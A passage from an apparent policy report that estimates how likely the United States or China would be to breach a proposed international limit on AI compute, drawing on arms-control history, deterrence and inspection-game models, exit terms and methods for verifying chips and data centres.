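The historical rates count violations that somebody discovered. The formula that turns the reference case's reported 14% back into 20%, (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*), can correct them too, with *r* as the reported rate, *d* as the chance of discovering a real violation and *f* as the chance of a false accusation. For past treaties *d* and *f* are unknown, so the best a forecaster can do is try several values. If the ten-year rate of 15% from the great-power treaties were a rate of reported violations, the true rate would be:

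| Chance of discovering a violation | No false accusations | 5% of compliant parties accused |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 19% | 13% |
| 50% | 30% | 22% |
| 30% | 50% | 40% |

The correction can be larger than the reported rate. It also magnifies errors, so with the reference case's values, each percentage point of error in the reported rate becomes 2.2 points in the corrected one. If the formula gives a negative answer, at least one of the inputs is wrong. For example, combining the NPT's ten-year rate of 0.9% with a 5% chance of false accusation gives a negative rate. Authorities clearly do not accuse 5% of innocent NPT members each decade, since nobody suspects most of them.

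The right correction for undetected violations also depends on how old the record is. Robert Kaufman, a historian whom Downs and colleagues cite, argues that the United States failed to detect most of Japan's naval violations. A forecaster relying on American findings in 1935 would therefore have needed a much larger correction than one who uses what historians know now. Violations under recent treaties have had less time to come out, so compliance may have improved less since the 1930s than it appears to have.

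Baker gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programmes remain hidden. States want a finished weapon to deter enemies and impress others, so they usually announce it. Of the ten states that acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce them. A change of leadership or circumstances can also expose an old programme, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya. The first reason would be weaker for compute, because a state could secretly use an AI system from a hidden data centre for cyber operations or weapons research. A larger share of violations could well go undiscovered than in the nuclear case.

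### What the quantitative studies measured

Baker's review is a set of historical case studies, based largely on public reports from the IAEA and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit. It compares three families of agreements: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, US-Soviet and US-Russian arms limits, and bans on nuclear tests. In each family, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure and detected the few serious attempts to cheat, though weaker earlier systems did fail. Because the strong systems faced so few attempts, their record is much weaker evidence of their reliability than it seems.

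The Vela incident of 1979 is the most important doubtful breach of a test ban. Mixed evidence suggested that a member of the Partial Test Ban Treaty might have exploded a nuclear device, and analysts still disagree about whether the incident was a test. A count of breaches has to record such a case as 0 or 1, though a fraction would represent the evidence better.

A much broader study, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), reviewed 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties of all kinds and reached the conclusion in its title. Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders that the team found these evaluations by searching 11 databases and screening 24,096 records. When the researchers pooled the 82 better studies, only trade and finance treaties consistently worked. In other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the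 only feature negotiators could add with some prospect of improving the results.

These findings concern the effects of treaties, which can differ sharply from compliance. Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that members of the International Whaling Convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. The INF Treaty is nearly the opposite case. Russia apparently violated it, but by then the two sides had destroyed more than 2,600 missiles, and five years after the first American accusation Russia had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the banned type. A compute limit with a fixed threshold could fail the way the whaling quotas did if algorithms kept improving, because dangerous systems could then be built without any party breaking the limit.

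CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports on 13 quantitative studies of the NPT, with varied results. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compiled the list. Their own 2016 study tried to account for states' reasons for joining, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS summarises their two explanations. The treaty gives states information about one another, which gives them more to lose by cheating, and it strengthens domestic opponents of a weapons programme. Both explanations are plausible, but the effect is very hard to isolate statistically because almost every country has joined, which leaves a tiny comparison group. The states that stayed out also include some that wanted the bomb most.

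The Uppsala data are more useful for studying the conditions under which states comply or cheat. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, found that nearly 40% of 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 had no oversight at all, so a lack of recorded violations under one of them may only mean that nobody checked. They also count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Much of the experience with inspections therefore comes from years when Washington and Moscow were on unusually good terms. Two governments signing a compute agreement while distrusting each other would not have that advantage, which is a reason to set the starting rate somewhat above the 10% from the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties.

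### Whether high compliance is good news

Lawyers and political scientists disagree about why recorded compliance is so high. *On Compliance*, by Abram and Antonia Chayes, starts by denying that anyone can measure compliance. It asks how a statistician should weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. It treats the belief that states usually keep their promises and the belief that they break them whenever doing so serves their interests as assumptions, and recommends adopting the more useful one. A forecaster can avoid part of this difficulty by asking about a single obligation over a fixed period, but must still choose a denominator, as the table of rates above shows.

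Chayes and Chayes prefer to assume that states tend to comply with treaties. Officials cannot constantly reassess the pros and cons of every treaty, so they follow the existing rule unless something important changes. Anyone in a bureaucracy who proposes an open violation has to overcome a strong presumption against it. Negotiators have also adjusted the text to suit the governments it will bind, and those governments feel some obligation to obey the law. When states fail to comply, the cause is often vague wording or a lack of administrative capacity. On this view, the parties should manage much non-compliance through consultation and technical help.

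Downs and colleagues accept that recorded compliance is high but think it may show very little about difficult treaties. They compare states to school orchestras that make few mistakes because they play easy pieces. The important factor is an agreement's depth, or how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States have little to gain from cheating on a shallow agreement, so it needs little enforcement.

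In a simple model of tariffs, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff if they had no agreement. Each does better if both cut tariffs, but better still if it cheats while the other complies. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperation. The treaty holds only if each country would lose more from being punished than it would gain by cheating. With an interest rate of 5% per period, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

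Early nuclear agreements required little of the states that signed them. The interim SALT agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and allowed the Soviet Union to finish those it had started. SALT II, which never entered into force, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. Compliance with limits like these is weak evidence that states would comply with real cuts. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was far more ambitious, and states deliberately violated it.

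The INF Treaty and START I are harder to reconcile with Downs and colleagues' theory that deep cuts require strong enforcement. The INF Treaty abolished a class of missiles and START I cut warheads by about 40%, yet neither had strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts may have been shallower than they look, because the Soviet political system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. This is a fair point about the early 1990s, but it makes their theory difficult to refute, since almost any successful treaty can look shallow once relations have improved.

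States may comply with treaties because the treaties constrain them, or only because states that would not comply don't join. According to Duck of Minerva's *international institutions mobilize* (2013), states seldom join institutions that require things they have no intention of doing, but membership may still change their behaviour by mobilising domestic groups that favour compliance. Jana von Stein (2005) examined this question statistically for a commitment to the International Monetary Fund not to restrict certain payments. After she allowed for unobserved differences between countries that had and had not made the commitment, the commitment itself seemed to have little effect.

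Demanding treaties may not deter governments at every stage. Using the Uppsala data, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of verification mechanisms in a treaty and the share of signatories that failed to ratify it. If anything, ratification rates were slightly higher for treaties with more verification. But the finding covers only treaties that governments had already agreed to sign, and a state that opposes inspections can get them removed during negotiations.

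The two sides would forecast similar compliance with mild agreements but not with demanding ones. Under either theory, two governments should mostly comply with a duty to declare large training runs if they negotiated it freely and both want warning of such runs. A ban on training at a scale that companies already use would be deep by any measure, so compliance rates from shallow treaties would overstate how likely states are to comply with it. The reference case lies in between. Its depth depends on how many chips each government would otherwise have kept outside monitored sites, which cannot be inferred from the limit of 50,000 H100e.

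### Which treaties resemble a compute limit

The US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties are useful precedents for limits on AI compute because they bound two rivals, each able to build the prohibited weapons and afraid that the other would. Their inspection arrangements are also a natural model. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. The analogy is weakest on civilian use, because missiles have little value outside the armed forces, whereas a data centre that trains a prohibited system may also serve hospitals and online shops.

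The NPT is a better match on that point. Its inspectors also account for materials with legitimate uses, at facilities that are often run by private companies and whose owners want to protect their secrets. Baker considers chips easier to track in one respect, because so few firms can make the best ones. But enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and chips leave no obvious equivalent. Inspectors of AI might also have to judge what software was doing, which nuclear inspectors have never needed to do.

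The Biological Weapons Convention is the pessimistic comparison for limits on AI compute. A War on the Rocks article on verifying AI limits draws on work by political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who contrast missile silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed and easy to distinguish from civilian buildings, but a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The article puts advanced compute between the two because a training cluster is a visible industrial plant, but outsiders can't see what it is used for. Attempts to add inspections to the convention failed partly because of concerns about commercial secrets, and chip owners would have similar objections.

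The Washington Naval Treaty seems an underrated comparison for limits on AI compute. It limited an industrial product during an arms race, and its parties included the strongest naval powers of the day. Other navies could see a new cruiser but could not easily check its weight. It would be similarly hard to check whether a state had understated the number of chips in a known data centre. However, the treaty had no inspectors, so its violation rate probably overstates how often states would break an agreement with good verification.

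Forecasters could choose comparisons more systematically in two ways. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) has scored the intensity of verification in 31 agreements, based on the number of inspection mechanisms, the depth of access, who carries out the inspections, and whether they happen automatically or on request. Forecasters could start with the agreements whose scores are closest to that of the proposed compute limit. They could also use the 22 cases since the end of the First World War in *Conventional arms control agreements in Europe*, which includes great-power rivalry among the conditions it tests. Neither method would produce many cases that involve two great powers and a technology with large civilian markets.

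A reasonable starting estimate is therefore a 10% to 25% chance that the United States or China would deliberately breach the reference case's limit over ten years. The lower end comes from the record of the US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties, taken at face value. The upper end allows for the disputed cases, some undiscovered cheating and a more hostile relationship than in the 1990s. If the agreement had no inspections, the closest precedent would be the Biological Weapons Convention, which one of the two superpowers violated for years by running a secret weapons programme.

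## What makes a state comply, cheat or withdraw

The starting estimate of 10% to 25% comes from governments that had very different reasons to cheat. A forecaster can adjust it for a particular country by comparing what that country would gain from cheating with what it would lose if the other side found out.

### The detection probability needed to deter

Let *G* be the gain from a violation that nobody detects, *C* the cost of a detected one, and *d* the detection probability. If compliance is worth zero, cheating pays on average when

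(1 − *d*)·*G* > *d*·*C*

The risk of detection deters a government from cheating only if it believes the probability of detection, *d*, is above *G*/(*G* + *C*), where *G* is its gain from a successful violation and *C* is its loss from a detected one. If it would gain 4 and lose 1, it will comply only if it believes *d* is above 80%. If it would gain 1 and lose 4, the threshold is 20%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of *G* to *C*, so they can be measured in any common unit. The government's belief about *d* could be quite different from the inspectors' real ability to detect violations.

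The simple model assumes that detection wipes out the gain, that punishment always follows, and that nobody punishes the innocent. Relaxing these assumptions one at a time raises the threshold:

| Assumption | Detection needed if *G* = 4, *C* = 1 | Detection needed if *G* = 1, *C* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 80% | 20% |
| A compliant state has a 5% chance of a false finding and the same punishment | 81% | 24% |
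| The other side punishes only a quarter of the violations it detects | 94% | 50% |
| The cheater keeps its gain after detection | No detection rate deters | 25% |

The last row resembles the INF case, in which Russia still had its 9M729 missiles after the United States accused it of violating the treaty. A state that had already trained a powerful AI system in secret would also keep most of what it had gained.

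False findings of cheating weaken deterrence because a state can be punished even if it is honest. Kokotajlo, who led the work on Plan A, describes one way this could happen in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview about the plan, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Smugglers have brought so many chips into China that its government may not know where they all are. The government could then fail to account for them while complying in good faith, and Washington would probably not believe that it was complying.

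A forecaster who knew a state's *G* and *C* could use the model to predict whether it would cheat. A forecaster who doesn't know them can get a probability by estimating how likely different values are. In the reference case *d* is 50%, so the state would cheat if *G* is greater than *C*, and a forecaster who sees a 20% chance of that would forecast a 20% chance of a violation. If better inspections raised *d* to 80%, the state would cheat only if *G* were more than four times *C*. If the forecaster gave that a 5% chance, the forecast would fall to 5%.

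### When harsher penalties do not reduce cheating

The threshold is based on a fixed chance of detection, but inspectors choose how hard to look and look less hard when they expect compliance. Game theorists model this as an inspection game. In the invented version below, the inspecting side loses 1 whenever it inspects and 10 if a violation goes uninspected. An inspection always finds a violation in time to prevent any harm.

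| | Inspector inspects | Inspector does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | State 0, inspector −1 | State 0, inspector 0 |
| State cheats | State −4, inspector −1 | State +1, inspector −10 |

The only equilibrium here, meaning a pair of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone, is one in which both the inspector and the state act unpredictably. If the inspector always inspects, the state complies and the inspections waste money. If the inspector then stops, the state cheats, and the inspector has reason to start again.

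Suppose the state cheats with probability *p* and the inspector inspects with probability *q*. The inspector is willing to vary its choice only if inspecting and not inspecting have the same expected loss, so 1 = 10*p* and *p* is 10%. The state is willing to vary its choice only if cheating and complying have the same expected payoff, so (1 − *q*) × 1 = *q* × 4 and *q* is 20%, which is the deterrence threshold from before.

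The state's rate of cheating therefore depends on the inspector's costs, and the inspector's rate of inspection depends on the state's gains and penalties. If the penalty rises from 4 to 9, the inspector can keep the state indifferent between cheating and complying by inspecting 10% of the time instead of 20%, and the state still cheats 10% of the time. In 1,000 such decisions, the state would cheat 100 times under either penalty, but the inspector would find 20 violations under the lighter penalty and 10 under the harsher one. Because reported violations would fall by half, a forecaster who had predicted that harsher penalties would reduce cheating would wrongly conclude that the prediction was correct.

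The cost and reliability of inspections do affect how often states cheat. Halving the cost of an inspection would cut the cheating rate from 10% to 5%. If each inspection found only half of the violations, the rate would instead rise from 10% to 20%.

This is an argument against lowering a forecast of cheating merely because a treaty threatens heavy sanctions, but it depends on the inspector being free to adjust how often it inspects. If the treaty committed the inspector to inspecting 25% of the time, cheating would bring the state an average loss of 0.25, so it would comply, and a harsher penalty would make cheating even less attractive. Forecasters should therefore check whether the text sets a minimum number of inspections or leaves the number to governments that may lose interest after a few quiet years. A state deciding once whether to build a secret data centre is also unlikely to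 randomise, so in that case the 10% is better understood as the inspector's uncertainty about what the state will do.

### What inspections give away

States often refuse more inspection, even when it seems the obvious remedy. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, but the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have had to visit some sites because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides never agreed, and that year's treaty did not ban underground tests.

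A 2026 War on the Rocks article on verifying AI limits recounts this episode. It also applies to AI compute limits a theory by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of its rival's facilities to judge whether the rival is complying, but the same access can reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. This conflict is worst when satellites and other outside monitoring are not enough, and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and prohibited work go on side by side.

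Combined with the deterrence threshold, the theory implies that an agreement is hardest to reach when cheating is most tempting. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 to each side, inspections that detect 20% of violations expose secrets worth 1, and inspections that detect 80% expose secrets worth 4. When cheating is unattractive (*G* = 1, *C* = 4), the weak inspections are enough to deter it and both sides can sign. When cheating is tempting (*G* = 4, *C* = 1), only the strong inspections deter it, and the secrets they expose are worth more than the agreement. Governments may still sign a version with weak inspections for the sake of appearances, but they would probably violate it more often than a typical treaty.

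A data centre is hard to inspect without learning too much. To check that a training run stayed under a threshold, monitors might ask what chips the operator has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used, and what training work they do. From the answers, monitors could also work out how fast the country can mobilise its compute and which sites do national-security work. War on the Rocks proposes that monitoring be "filterable", so that the inspected party can confirm that a compliance report contains nothing else of value. It says that whether this can be done against a hostile state is conjecture.

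Improvements in AI could worsen disputes over inspections. Software that detects a prohibited training run can also infer a laboratory's research schedule from a series of innocuous reports, and a rival could store those reports and analyse them years later with better systems. This gives the inspected state more reason to restrict access, while opponents of the agreement in the rival state can cite any remaining uncertainty to demand more. These pressures seem more likely to lead a state to refuse inspections or suspend the agreement than to build a secret data centre.

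### How large a head start a defector would get

For AI, the gain from cheating depends heavily on how much of a head start it provides. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, model two powers that can either keep an agreement or break it and race for dominance. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. Winning the race is worth U(W), and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first power to defect wins, if there is no catastrophe. Defecting does not pay when

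U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state complies unless defecting first would give it more than a 74% chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think that fast detection could keep that chance close to 50%. The threshold is sensitive to the value of winning, and drops to 56% if winning is worth twice as much as keeping the agreement. The chance of catastrophe would then have to be about a third to raise the threshold to 75%.

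The paper also says that no head start makes defection worthwhile if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), but the inequality gives a cutoff of 1 − 1/U(W). The difference matters when victory is very valuable. If U(W) is 3 and the chance of catastrophe is 40%, the agreement is stable under the paper's rule, yet a defector certain to win would expect 1.8 from racing and 1 from complying.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI. Counting defeat as 0.3 instead of 0 lowers the limit in the main example from 74% to 68%, so counting it as 0 makes agreements look somewhat more stable than they are.

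They use the model to compare two agreements built on chips with a tamper-resistant security processor. In a verification-based agreement, the processor reports what the chip has done, but the owner can still run anything. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chip blocks forbidden work. A state that secretly found a way around the rules could then race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. Under a verification-based agreement, the rival could respond at once, so the defector would have a smaller head start. But this kind of agreement can collapse very suddenly, because both sides have unrestricted chips ready to use.

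This ranking would reverse if a few hours of rule-breaking could bring a decisive advantage, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in 2025. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A could create something close to that situation by making an intelligence explosion much faster. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves at an accelerating rate. Plan A holds back software progress while the world's stock of compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It estimates that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so one that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. These figures are extrapolated from a scenario and deserve little confidence. But if the direction is right, P(W|D) would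 rise every year, which is another reason to expect deliberate breaches late in an agreement.

### How exit terms change behaviour

A government that wants to exceed a limit can also leave the agreement openly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how such an agreement might end, assuming that no party can switch off another's chips. The main penalty for a violation is then damage to the violator's reputation. Even that penalty depends on states with advanced AI still wanting to trade with states without it, which Finke considers uncertain. In the deterrence threshold, *C* could therefore be small, so *d* would have to be high.

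Different rules for ending or relaxing the limits create different incentives. If the limits have a fixed expiry date, developers who expect no renewal can spend the final years preparing to race. If the limits loosen after a period without AI accidents, someone who wants to keep them can stage an accident. If a treaty has no exit, a government that changes its mind can only obey or cheat, and Finke expects more violations when an agreement preserves too little sovereignty.

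Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw because of extraordinary events after giving four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

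The notice period can determine whether a state withdraws or cheats. For example, cheating is worth 1.5 on average to a state with *G* = 4, *C* = 1 and a 50% chance of detection. If withdrawing openly is worth 2 with four months' notice, the state withdraws. If it is worth only 1 with two years' notice, because the rival has longer to prepare, the state cheats. A short notice period should therefore make violation less likely and withdrawal more likely. A state that has already given notice is still bound until the period ends, but it has less reputation left to protect, so the notice period is a time to expect violations.

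### The political dispute over Plan A

Plan A and its critics disagree mainly about whether strong verification would make a deal acceptable. Friedman argues that it would not, because a shared fear of dangerous AI does not settle which country ends up ahead. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington would be least willing to accept. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. Inspectors can detect violations, but they cannot give a state a reason to keep accepting the rules after its leaders or relative power change.

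Kokotajlo bases his case on what each side would face without a deal. A country losing the race would gain from an enforced tie, because otherwise it would face a rival with far more capable AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he concedes that Chinese leaders probably believe their position will improve with time, and that they are unlikely to want a deal while they believe this. He expects them to change their minds if they see that America's advantage in compute will keep it ahead. He tentatively names the United States as the side less likely to want a deal, because it leads. He still thinks Americans have reasons to agree, including the danger of war and the possibility that a president or company executive could use superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to take power at home.

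Aarne and Petrie's model supports the argument about the trailing side. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a state with a 20% chance of victory would expect only 0.27 from racing and should accept a tie worth 1. Its rival, with an 80% chance, would expect 1.08 and stay out of an agreement unless it received concessions or came to believe the chance of catastrophe exceeded about 17%. Plan A includes such a concession, a guaranteed American advantage in compute.

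It is much less certain that China sees itself as losing. Finke puts the American lead in AI models at about seven months. A critic of the AI Futures Project scenario doubts that such a lead would bring dominance, and points out that China is ahead in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal and the United States would have more.

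Friedman's objection seems to explain how the agreement might end better than it explains why nobody would sign it. A trailing country may well sign to avoid defeat, but Plan A would then help it catch up. That would remove its reason for signing and give the leading country a new reason to leave.

The plan's main answer to defection is mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side can destroy the data centres that the other has built since the deal. Forethought doubts that either would do it. Nuclear deterrence works because a country expects retaliation if it attacks, but here the country punishing a violation would expect retaliation, and would lose much of its own economy. China would have another reason to hesitate, because the destruction would leave the United States with about ten times as much compute as China, up from less than twice as much.

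Kokotajlo replies that the punishment should be so damaging that governments would use it only against an extreme threat. He accepts that other countries might let a determined American president go ahead, but thinks this would still be better than never having had a deal. If he is right about how governments would use the threat, *C* is very large for an open race to superintelligence and much smaller for a moderate breach. Hiding 80,000 H100e in the reference case would probably lead to sanctions or a diplomatic crisis, so the threat of destroying data centres may not deter it.

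### What a forecaster can observe

Nobody outside a government can measure *G* or *C* directly, but outsiders can observe some of the conditions behind them. The directions below follow from the models and arguments above, and nobody has tested them on compute agreements.

| Change | What to watch | Chance of a violation | Chance of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's advantage grows | Months between the best American and Chinese models | Up for the leader, down for the other side | Up for the leader, down for the other side |
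| Leaders become more afraid of uncontrolled AI | Official statements, willingness to accept inspectors | Down | Down |
| Leaders become more convinced that winning would be decisive | Military plans, secret state projects | Up | Up |
| Domestic opposition grows | Lobbying, votes in the legislature, election campaigns | Unclear | Up |
| The notice period is longer | The treaty's text | Up | Down |

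Belief that AI is dangerous and belief that it could bring a decisive victory often rise together, because both come from expecting very powerful AI. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* describes artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual work, as less central to leading Chinese developers' thinking. A government that shared their outlook would have less to gain from cheating, but also less reason to sign an agreement or accept inspectors. But fear can change quickly. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games, and in a fair number of them the United States and China agreed to shut down AI development, usually too late to prevent a disaster. The organisers want such an agreement, so the games are weak evidence of how likely one is.

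In the United States, opposition to limits would probably be open, and more likely to lead to withdrawal or a refusal to fund inspections than to a secret programme. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls federal funding, and a new president can reverse a predecessor's policy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from one of the leading American AI companies, calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of China. Forethought notes that Nvidia has already successfully lobbied the government to remove export controls on its chips.

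The historical violation rate already reflects the incentives of states in past treaties, so a forecaster should adjust only for how a new agreement differs from those treaties. If the starting forecast is 15%, a factor that doubles the odds of a violation raises it to 26%, and one that halves the odds lowers it to 8%. No data show whether a long notice period or a seven-month lead deserves an adjustment that large. The factors also overlap. Doubling the odds separately for a wide lead, a belief in decisive victory and a secret military project would raise the forecast from 15% to 59%, even though all three might be signs of one decision to win the race.

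## Checking declared data centres and tracking chips

Some governments will comply only if they believe inspectors would probably catch them cheating. Whether inspectors could do so depends on tools that have mostly been proposed but not built. This section covers tools for checking the chips and data centres that a party has declared, not the separate problem of finding undeclared ones.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the fullest account of these tools, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. Their RAND working paper, which had not yet been through peer review, covers AI work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. To be confident that a party is complying, an inspecting government has to establish four things:

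- The party really did the computing that it declared.
- That computing obeyed the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale computing.
- The party has no large undeclared data centres.

A party that wants to cheat needs to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest, so the overall probability of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations inside declared data centres but only 30% of hidden data centres, a forecaster should use a figure close to 30%. Baker and colleagues note an exception, since a party could commit several small violations that add up to a large one.

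They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four points on its own.

| Layer | What it examines | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip's own signed record of its work | Current features are probably breakable |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | The most revealing taps need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals | Wide margins of error |
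| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Violators may involve only a few loyal people |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, computer intrusion | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Several layers of checks together are more likely to catch a violation than any one check. Three independent layers that each catch half of violations would together catch 87.5%. Real layers would be less independent, because a small, closely watched team could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human sources all at once.

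### Chip registers and location checks

A chip register lists each chip's location and owner, and inspectors check a random sample of entries against the actual chips. Baker and colleagues propose following samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Chips already sold are harder to cover because someone has to find them first. In the MIRI report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to looking for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several smaller sites.

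Suppose a party registers 2 million H100s and secretly moves 80,000 of them, or 4%. If inspectors pick 74 entries at random and check for the chips in person, there is a 95% chance that they will find at least one missing. But large inventories also contain honest mistakes. If 1% of entries were wrong, the same check would find a missing chip at an honest party 52% of the time. A sample of 1,000 would distinguish the two, because about 10 chips would be missing at the honest party and about 50 at the cheating one. Sampling a register therefore takes little effort and is accurate, provided that inspectors can get into the buildings. It cannot detect chips that were never registered.

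Chips can also confirm their location remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method, in which a server at a known place sends a signal and the chip replies with proof of its identity. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is less than 1,500 km away. A slow reply proves little, since networks are often slow. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. The main weakness is that the chip proves its identity with a secret key, which current chips are not designed to protect against a well-resourced attacker, according to MIRI's *Summary*, an informal 2026 digest of the Scher and Thiergart report.

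The largest test of chip tracking so far is probably Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use the tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, so the tool covers only a small share of Nvidia's chips.

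The number of chips covered by Nvidia's tracking tool does not show how much smuggling it would detect, partly because the customers who install it are presumably the least likely to smuggle. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that the tool sends no data directly to Nvidia and cannot identify smuggled stock by itself. On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the server maker Gigabyte said that servers with advanced Nvidia chips, reportedly found in Shanghai, were ones it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia.

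It would also be hard to persuade China to accept Nvidia's tool in a treaty. When the company was developing its location feature, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned it about whether such features could give the United States secret access to Chinese systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denied that they could.

The American chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are practical. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that the company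 could comply. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The checks would show only where chips are, which matters for the reference case's limit of 50,000 H100e outside monitored sites but would not help enforce a cap on training.

### Inspectors, cameras and staff

Human inspectors can count chips, look for signs of tampering and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start this almost immediately, because it needs access rather than new technology. The IAEA already uses cameras that reveal tampering, and its inspectors read the recordings on site, so nothing has to leave the building electronically. It also inspects nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and inspectors could do the same at data centres.

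A camera can show that nobody has removed a thousand servers but not what the servers are computing, so Baker and colleagues treat cameras and site visits as supplements to the six layers.

Staff may know about violations that cameras cannot record. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. A government planning a secret project would therefore keep the team small and select its members for loyalty. As AI systems take over more of the engineering, companies will also need fewer staff, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

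### Measuring power and network traffic

Physical sensors could estimate how much computing a data centre does, and inspectors would compare the estimate with the party's declarations. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing, too little is left over for a large violation. But power use is an imprecise measure of the number of operations performed. Baker and colleagues report that chips can achieve anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. An honest operator with inefficient software might therefore be unable to account for all its chip time.

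These margins of error matter more as data centres grow. If a party declares 1 million H100e and inspectors can account for 95% of the computing, the other 5% is 50,000 H100e. Running at full speed for a year, that capacity could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations, around 1,600 times the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

Sensors might also detect training from its pattern of power use. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state disguises the work, but easier if inspectors get temporary access to the code and learn what permitted work looks like. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) covers physical signals in general. At a machine-learning workshop in Seoul in 2026, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari presented a paper on detecting hidden training from telemetry, the readings that equipment reports about itself. *Verifying Declared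 AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current in Nvidia H200 chips during training, inference (running a finished model for users) and non-AI work. Some of the recordings contain training hidden within declared inference. Such data can be used to measure how often a sensor misses hidden training and how often it wrongly flags an honest operator, though a state would try harder to hide training than most test data can represent.

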